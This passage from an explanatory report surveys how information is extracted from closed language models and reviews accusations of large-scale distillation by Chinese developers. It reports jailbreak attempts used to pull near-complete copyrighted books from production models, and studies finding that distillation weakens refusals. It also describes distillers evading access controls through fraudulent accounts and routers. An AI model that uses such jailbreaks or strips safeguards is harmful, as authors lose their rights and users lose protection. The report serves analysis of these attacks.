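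Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, worked out how to infer the settings by sending the same prompt many times. The attacker counts how often each token comes next, which gives an estimate of the final probabilities. The attacker also needs the model's original probabilities for two tokens, either from the API or from a public copy of the same model. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the original probabilities and $p'_i$ and $p'_j$ are the final ones, the temperature is

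$$\tau = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(p'_i/p'_j)}.$$

In the earlier three-token example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities were about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a product uses a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities change to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first two probabilities is 1 before the change and 2 after it, so the temperature is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

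Top-k and nucleus sampling settings can also be inferred from a model's outputs. With top-k sampling, only $k$ different next tokens can appear for any given prompt, so counting them reveals $k$. Nucleus sampling rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so dividing a token's original probability by its final one gives an estimate of the threshold $p$. In the three-token model with a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling would keep the first two tokens, and the first token's probability would rise from 0.665 to 0.731. Dividing 0.665 by 0.731 gives 0.91, close to the true threshold.

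Naseh and colleagues' attack cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3, but they had set the sampling methods themselves and did not attack a real product. Later work has needed less access but has used small and medium-sized open models. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates temperature from a finished text, using a separate model's logits as a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detects when a service has changed its temperature or nucleus threshold.

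### The mix of training data

Developers of closed models rarely reveal what they trained on, but many publish the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most common neighbouring pair in a body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats thousands of times. The published list of merges therefore shows which pair was most common at each step.

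Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and computer code. In a million characters, "t" followed by "h" appears 30,000 times in English and 10,000 times in code. A semicolon followed by a new line never appears in English but appears 25,000 times in code. If the semicolon pair comes first in the list, it must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture. With $x$ as the share of English, and counting in thousands,

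$$25(1-x) \ge 30x + 10(1-x),$$

so English made up at most a third of the text. Each further merge adds more limits of this kind. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, combined thousands of them and solved for the proportions that fitted best. On tokenizers they had built from known mixtures, the estimates were far more accurate than those of simpler methods.

The researchers then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text for GPT-3.5's and Claude's was code. This required no queries to the models, and the hardest cases took up to a day of computation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) addressed a narrower question, whether a particular dataset was in a tokenizer's training text, and found that a recent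 OpenAI tokenizer contained tokens distinctive enough for such tests.

Both methods describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For example, a developer might train a tokenizer on extra foreign-language text to prepare for future models. The inference also depends on the developer publishing the tokenizer.

### Memorised text

Models can sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) obtained such passages from an early version of ChatGPT. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long, nearly exact passages, and measured what share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's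 Stone* they had recovered in a single run:

| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. The book was also an unusually easy target. They tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorised, and in most experiments they recovered 10% of the text or less. When they checked again in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the four systems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

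Training data extraction recovers data from a model, not the model itself. Someone who recovers a novel from Claude gets a copy of the novel but learns nothing about how Claude computes its answers. This usually harms the author, or a person whose private details were in the training data. Training data extraction is easy to confuse with model extraction because both start with queries to a closed model, and Carlini, Jagielski and several of their co-authors have worked on both.

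### Which model is answering

A customer may want to know whether a service is running the model it advertises or a cheaper substitute. Asking the model is unreliable. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *Just Ask* experiments, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

A statistical comparison can test whether a service is running the model it claims to run. If the real model answers a certain question with "yes" 70% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time, a few hundred answers from each will usually reveal the difference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) developed such tests for whole texts and tried them on a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. The tester needs answers from a trusted copy of the model, which are easy to get if the model is open. If it is closed, the tester may only be able to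 check whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the model behind a product without a copy of it. They first recovered the product's hidden prompt, then gave the prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers were most similar to the product's. They identified the correct model for 72% of 60 test services.

Log-probabilities can identify a model more exactly. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the ellipsoid formed by a model's outputs as a signature, because an output that lies on one model's ellipsoid almost certainly came from that model. The signature is hard to forge because computing a large model's ellipsoid takes a lot of resources, but it lacks the security guarantees of cryptography. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) instead uses the order in which a model ranks its tokens, and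 proves that finding weights that produce the same rankings is extremely hard in general. It is not known, for either signature, whether someone could fake individual outputs without finding the weights.

These signatures would not help a company prove that a competitor had distilled its model, because any change to the weights changes the signature, and a student model has different weights from its teacher. The signatures also require log-probabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered these, and only for a handful of models.

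### Estimating size from speed, price and knowledge

The tighter APIs of 2026 still leak some information about architecture. Ellis and colleagues used unusual prompts that make a model sample from a very wide range of tokens. They repeated each prompt up to a million times to collect log-probabilities, one at a time, for the same tokens across many prompts, then estimated the model's hidden dimension from the resulting table. On 32 open models, their estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

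To estimate depth, they measured how long a model took to start answering. For a long prompt of $\ell$ tokens, the time is roughly

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the hidden dimension, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software. The researchers found $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing open models, then solved for $L$ and used it to estimate the total number of weights. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and size averaged about 50%, even when they already knew the hidden dimension.

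An attacker doesn't know the true $\beta$ of a commercial service. If the service's hardware is twice as fast as the attacker assumes, the attacker will estimate half the true number of layers. Ellis and colleagues did not test any closed service. Finding the hidden dimension typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

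Price is an even weaker guide to a model's size because it also reflects the provider's profit margin and any discounts. In addition, the cost of running a mixture-of-experts model depends more on how many weights it uses for each token than on its total size.

Size also affects how many facts a model can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from text alone, using 1,400 questions about obscure facts such as the year an organisation was founded. A model can't deduce such a year, so it must have stored it to answer correctly. The method compares a closed model's score with the scores of open models of known size. The estimate could be wrong if the closed model's training data contained more or fewer obscure facts than the open models' data did.

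### What querying has recovered

| Feature | Recovered? | From what output | Cost | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | Yes, for five OpenAI models; roughly for open models behind tighter APIs | Log-probabilities with logit bias; single log-probabilities | $1 to $800; about 400 billion tokens | 2024; July 2026 |
| Last layer | Yes, for two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown transformation | Log-probabilities with logit bias | $4 and $12 | 2024 |
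| Full weights | No, for any commercial language model; one block of about a million parameters in the laboratory | All of the block's output numbers, with free choice of inputs | A quarter to half a query per parameter at the largest size | December 2026 |
| Architecture | In part: type of normalisation for two OpenAI models; rough depth and size for open models | Log-probabilities; response times | Little beyond the cost of finding the hidden dimension | 2024; July 2026 |
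| System prompt | Yes, though often only as a paraphrase | Text | Under $1 per prompt on GPT-4 in 2023 | January 2026 |
| Sampling settings | Yes, in test set-ups | Repeated answers and some original probabilities | $0.80 to $40 | 2023 |
| Training data: mix | Estimated for the tokenizer's data | Published tokenizer, no queries | Up to a day of computation | 2024 |
| Training data: passages | Yes, including nearly whole books | Text | Up to several thousand attempts, then repeated queries | September 2025 |
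| Identity | Often, given a trusted copy or known candidates | Text; log-probabilities for signatures | Repeated queries to both models | 2024 to 2026 |
| Abilities | In part, by distillation | Text | Varies with the ability | 2026 |

The House bill opens with a non-binding finding that foreign entities' acquisition of "model weights, model architectures, and other technical characteristics" through extraction attacks threatens national security. Published research gives little support for the idea that these attacks can obtain weights or architectures. Researchers querying commercial language models have recovered the last layers of two small ones and a few details of architecture, but nothing close to a design that another developer could follow. Better undisclosed methods may exist, but the finding cites no evidence of any.

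The phrase "other technical characteristics" is vague enough to include prompts and sampling settings, which are easier to obtain. But stealing a prompt to copy a chatbot product would probably fall outside the bill's definition of an attack, because the thief would not be building or improving another model. The finding also lists weights and architectures as examples of "capabilities". A capability usually means something a model can do, such as writing code, and a competitor can copy that by distillation without learning the model's weights or architecture.

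## Copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs

A developer can distil a closed model, called the teacher, by collecting its answers to many questions and training a student model to write similar ones. The developer doesn't need to calculate any of the teacher's internal values. The student is usually an existing open model that can already write fluent text. Training it further, known as fine-tuning, adjusts its existing weights and costs far less than its original developer spent to produce them.

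### The procedure

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a small example from start to finish. The teacher was a Gemini model whose API returned its reasoning traces, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In "s1: Simple test-time scaling", researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were mathematics problems from websites. The rest included 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. The researchers sent each question to Gemini and saved its reasoning trace and answer.

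They then removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581 questions. Dropping every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve left 24,496. From these, they sampled 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces.

Training the student on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers tested it on questions they had kept out of the training data. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the student solved 15 problems, up from 8 before training. The Gemini teacher solved 18. The student solved 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning whenever it would have stopped, a technique that doesn't involve the teacher.

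The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Students trained on 1,000 random examples, or on the 1,000 with the longest traces, did much worse on AIME, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that most fine-tuning sets are far larger, with around a million questions, and that finding good questions is often the hardest part.

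### Training on probabilities and training on text

The classic method, introduced in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. An image classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, from which the student can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

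To make these small probabilities more visible, Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature $T$ in the softmax step. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

$$L = -\alpha T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln q_i \; - \; (1-\alpha) \ln \tilde{q}_c.$$

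Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for output $i$ at temperature $T$. The second part rewards the student for giving a high probability, $\tilde{q}_c$, to the correct answer $c$ at the normal temperature of 1. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

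In one experiment, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

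A closed model's customers rarely get these probabilities, so they train on text. If the teacher answers a question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote, given everything before it.

Text can replace the probabilities because the teacher picks each token about as often as its probability implies. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the first part of Hinton's loss (with $\alpha = 1$) is 0.90. It would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A developer who sees only the chosen token calculates a loss of 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which one the teacher picked. Over 1,000 answers, the teacher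 will pick the first token about 665 times, the second 245 times and the third 90 times, so the average loss is again 0.90.

The two averages agree only if the teacher picks tokens at a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens excluded. Text is also a noisier signal, so the student needs more examples. But a developer can use text even if the student's token vocabulary differs from the teacher's, and a student can give good answers without matching the teacher's probabilities closely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on text, though most of the industry now uses it that way.

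### Answers, actions and grades

The simplest output to collect is a final answer. For a translation or a short essay, the answer shows most of what the student model has to learn. For a hard mathematics problem, the answer may be a single number, and learning to produce it teaches the student little about how to solve other problems. A reasoning trace also contains the steps that lead to the answer.

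Records of tool use are another source of training data. Many customers now use models as agents, which read files, run commands and correct their own work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a record as a set of instructions and a task, followed by each action the agent took and its result. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a teacher model repairing a software project makes too broad a change, recovers, and confirms a narrower fix. A student model trained on the record can learn from the recovery as well as the fix. As *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) points out, these records are especially useful to weaker models, which seldom complete such tasks on their own and so have few successes to learn from.

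Student models pick up their teachers' working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on records of Claude's coding work. The student used all of Claude's types of action but relied more heavily than Claude on a few of them. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help the student succeed, but the evidence is thin, since successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and failed attempts shared 19.3%.

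A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The student then learns from its own attempts, without having to imitate the teacher's text. A simple program can check a sum, but only a highly capable model could judge the result of some tasks. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language. Lambert doubts that using a teacher this way helps much, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it, but neither Lambert nor CNAS measures the gain.

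### Why developers want reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are long, and the student can learn from every token. The mathematics examples that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model averaged about 6,100 tokens, while the answer to an AIME problem has at most three digits. Traces also contain material that is hard to find elsewhere. Solutions written by people often leave out the doubting and checking, as DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so a model trained on them has little chance to learn those habits.

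The traces don't have to be correct. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples in the s1 experiment to be correct, but the student still improved greatly. It seems to have learned how to work through problems more than the solutions to particular ones.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces makes distillation harder. According to Lambert, data without them would be very hard to train on. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that student models gained little from a closed model's answers and summaries alone, but that hiding the traces does not fully protect its reasoning ability. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on the summaries commercial models provide gave student models some of that ability. Providers also cannot easily hide an agent's actions when the customer's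 software has to carry them out.

### Style without ability in 2023

Distillation from closed language models became popular in 2023, when Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to imitate an OpenAI model. Similar projects followed, and the developers of one, Vicuna, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

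Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on a model's outputs can copy its abilities in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

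Standard tests, however, showed no improvement in coding or general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%. The crowd workers had apparently mistaken confident, well-organised answers for accurate ones.

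A narrower experiment in the same paper worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on them. Its score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. But Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities, rather than just one, might take a dataset closer in size to the one used to train a model from scratch.

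### Better students since 2025

DeepSeek distilled R1, its own reasoning model, into six smaller open models. It generated several answers to each reasoning question, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning traces that were hard to read. The full dataset, which also included material such as writing and translation, had 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the smaller models only to imitate these examples, without reinforcement learning.

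The table compares two of these students with the one from the s1 experiment, whose scores are from before the researchers made it reason for longer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Distillation examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 student, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
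| R1 student, 32 billion parameters | About 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | About 800,000 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Not applicable | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The larger R1 student came close to its teacher in mathematics but was further behind in science. The smallest student's results were even more uneven. It scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not use long reasoning, on the AIME mathematics test, but well below GPT-4o on science. In programming, it beat GPT-4o on one test and scored about half as high on another. A developer who tested only mathematics would have greatly overestimated the smallest student's overall ability.

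DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. For a model of this size, distillation from a strong teacher worked better than reinforcement learning alone and took much less computing power.

These students did much better than those of 2023, partly because they started from stronger models and learned from long traces on subjects close to the tests. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that 1,000 examples can be enough because the ability to reason is latent in the original model's weights. Gudibande and colleagues had explained the 2023 students' failures similarly. They thought fine-tuning mostly taught a model to use the knowledge it already had, which didn't help when it had too little. If both are right,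 distillation will be most useful to developers who already have a good model.

Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation, because a student model will make mistakes that its teacher never made, and the teacher's records don't show how to recover from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts, with guidance from the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation, including the on-policy kind, as widely used in training this year's frontier models.

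*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried this with a student that could consult its teacher during training but could not see the teacher's internal workings. Working alone afterwards, the student completed 59.8% of tasks across five domains. A student that only imitated the responses from those consultations reached 55.4%, and one that could consult the teacher but learned only from task rewards reached 47.5%. Imitation therefore produced most of the gain over training on rewards alone. The on-policy method also requires access to the teacher throughout training, whereas a developer can train a student to imitate saved responses without further access.

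### What the student's developer still needs

A student model has its own weights, and its architecture comes from the model its developer started with. The teacher's answers don't reveal how its owner trained it or provide the chips, software and practice problems used to train it. The student's developer also needs a capable starting model. DeepSeek trained R1's starting model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as it used to train the students that learned from R1's outputs.

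Imitation also tends to limit a student to roughly the level of its teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the reward can come from checking whether an answer is correct. An early version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME this way, without any worked examples. The training took 512 chips about 198 hours. Much smaller models did not improve meaningfully when DeepSeek tried the same approach on them.

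A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher with extra help. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a student that first imitated its teacher and then received guidance on its own attempts scored 4.7 points above a comparable system run by the teacher. But the student made only some of the decisions, and the system still sent the teacher about 45% as many requests as before, so the result doesn't show that a student can surpass its teacher unaided.

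Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, and describes the evidence as patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of several techniques used. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and that frontier companies could keep their best models to themselves.

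Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. In this view, a teacher model is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked examples. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the developers of some open models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers.

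### Whether students lose the teacher's safeguards

Critics of unauthorised distillation often argue that a student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is certainly true of filters that a provider runs separately from the model, because they are not part of the answers the student trains on. Such filters can greatly improve safety. DeepSeek, for example, rated R1's safety as moderate when the model ran alone and much better with its risk-control system running.

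Providers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a student can learn to refuse from the teacher's text. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT conversations became less toxic with more data and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. But a developer who collects only mathematics and code will get few refusals, and any developer can filter refusals out of the training data.

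More recent experiments suggest that distillation can also weaken refusals that the student had already learned. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks made students from several model families more willing to comply with harmful requests. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, and automated judges decided which answers were harmful. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that even training on a teacher's refusals of jailbreak prompts in several languages made students less safe. One possible reason is that a refusal shows the student what to write but not the reasoning behind it.

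*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that student models can acquire a modified teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Researchers had modified the teachers deliberately, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary commercial models.

Distillation therefore does not reliably preserve safeguards, but the student's developer can add new ones. DeepSeek, for example, used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train the model that rewarded R1 for safe behaviour. Developers who distil a closed model decide whether to do this based on their own priorities, and the closed model's owner has no control over that decision.

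### An illustrative cost

Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers, roughly the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic has attributed to three Chinese companies. If each answer contains 2,000 tokens and the provider charges $15 per million output tokens, the cost is

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}, \qquad 32{,}000 \times \$15 = \$480{,}000.$$

The length and price are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the questions, discounts, and the price of any disguised access.

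API prices vary widely between models. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* assumed a price of $4 per million output tokens for the teacher in its October 2026 experiment. At that price, the total would fall to $128,000. Each additional dollar per million tokens adds $32,000.

The assumed length of each exchange affects the estimated cost even more. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 each. The table treats all of these as output tokens, which overstates the cost if some were input, since providers usually charge less for input.

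| Total tokens | At $4 per million | At $15 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | $128,000 | $480,000 |
| 150 billion | $600,000 | $2.25 million |
| 400 billion | $1.6 million | $6 million |

A smaller collection can still be useful. Buying as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students would cost about $17,000 at the lower price and $65,000 at the higher one. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for training R1 itself cost $294,000, assuming it rented chips for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of the model DeepSeek started from, so a developer without such a model would have to spend far more.

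## The extraction campaigns reported since 2024 and the evidence for them

American AI companies and US officials have accused at least seven Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Most of the accusers have something to gain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the models in question, and Anthropic also supports tighter limits on chip exports to China. They have published many figures and descriptions, but very few of the records behind them.

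### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The dispute began when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. Within days, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. It also began raising the matter privately, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

Later that year, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to create R1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, quoted this finding to the committee in April 2026. He added that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve R1. But most models use external data, and it need not come from OpenAI.

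OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo that it sent to the committee on 12 February 2026 and also made public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, including by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story appeared in The News. Such code suggests that someone meant to train on the outputs, but it doesn't show which DeepSeek model was trained on them.

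DeepSeek had already given a partial answer five months before OpenAI's memo, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that the training text for V3, the model it built R1 from, came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3's pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). This reply doesn't address the accusations about routers and employees' code.

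### The first figures

On the day of OpenAI's memo, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning traces. Google attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world but named none, so its account only weakly supports Mahmood's statement that Google, Anthropic and xAI have all accused Chinese companies.

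Anthropic did name companies. On 23 February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
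| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewriting politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were as long as Lambert estimated for the whole set, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. That is close to the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train R1's smaller student models, so the exchanges could have noticeably improved particular skills. They would equal about 0.01% to 0.03% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

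Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for material obviously useful for training. Anthropic described prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. Others had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

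The case against MiniMax is the most complete, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company using Claude only for its own work might also switch quickly to a better model, but it would be less likely to send 13 million exchanges concentrated on a few abilities.

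Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on network addresses, account metadata and similar traces. It did not publish this evidence. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### Alibaba and the larger campaigns of 2026

Anthropic reported much larger campaigns after February. It next accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). On 10 September, it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. In the largest, Anthropic observed 151 million exchanges between May and July from a group of operators it linked to Alibaba. The operators sought Claude's reasoning traces, according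 to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

A campaign of 151 million exchanges is about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. At the exchange lengths Lambert estimated, it would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The amount of useful text is probably smaller, because coding agents resend much of the same text to the model at every step. But even a tenth of that total would be far more than any developer needs for ordinary fine-tuning.

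Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the electronics company Xiaomi of feeding conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then training on its responses. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and government-affiliated bodies. The users had no reason to expect that their conversations would be sent to an American company. Real conversations show developers what users actually ask for, which a team writing practice questions has to guess.

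In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Distillers could still be collecting final answers and records of agents' actions, which are also useful for training, and Anthropic can only count the extraction it knows about.

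### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Kratsios, the presidential science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a post on X, he wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. The platform, he wrote, let the company switch quickly between means of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia's advanced GB300 servers, some of them possibly in Thailand.

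CyberScoop noted that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew this, and that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment before publication. Moonshot said on its website that K3 performed worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but better than the other models it had tested.

Anthropic's September publication gives the accusation some support. One of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable class or the related Mythos class, so at least one campaign had reached Anthropic's newest models. However, Fable had not been out for long when K3 appeared, and pretraining a model with trillions of parameters takes months. Fable's answers could have shaped the later stages of K3's training, which can be much shorter, but probably not the pretraining. If the claim about GB300 servers is also true, Moonshot had plenty of computing power of its own, and distillation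 was only one reason for K3's performance.

### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory. They accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory lists American models for each company:

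| Company | Period | American models named | Purpose, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
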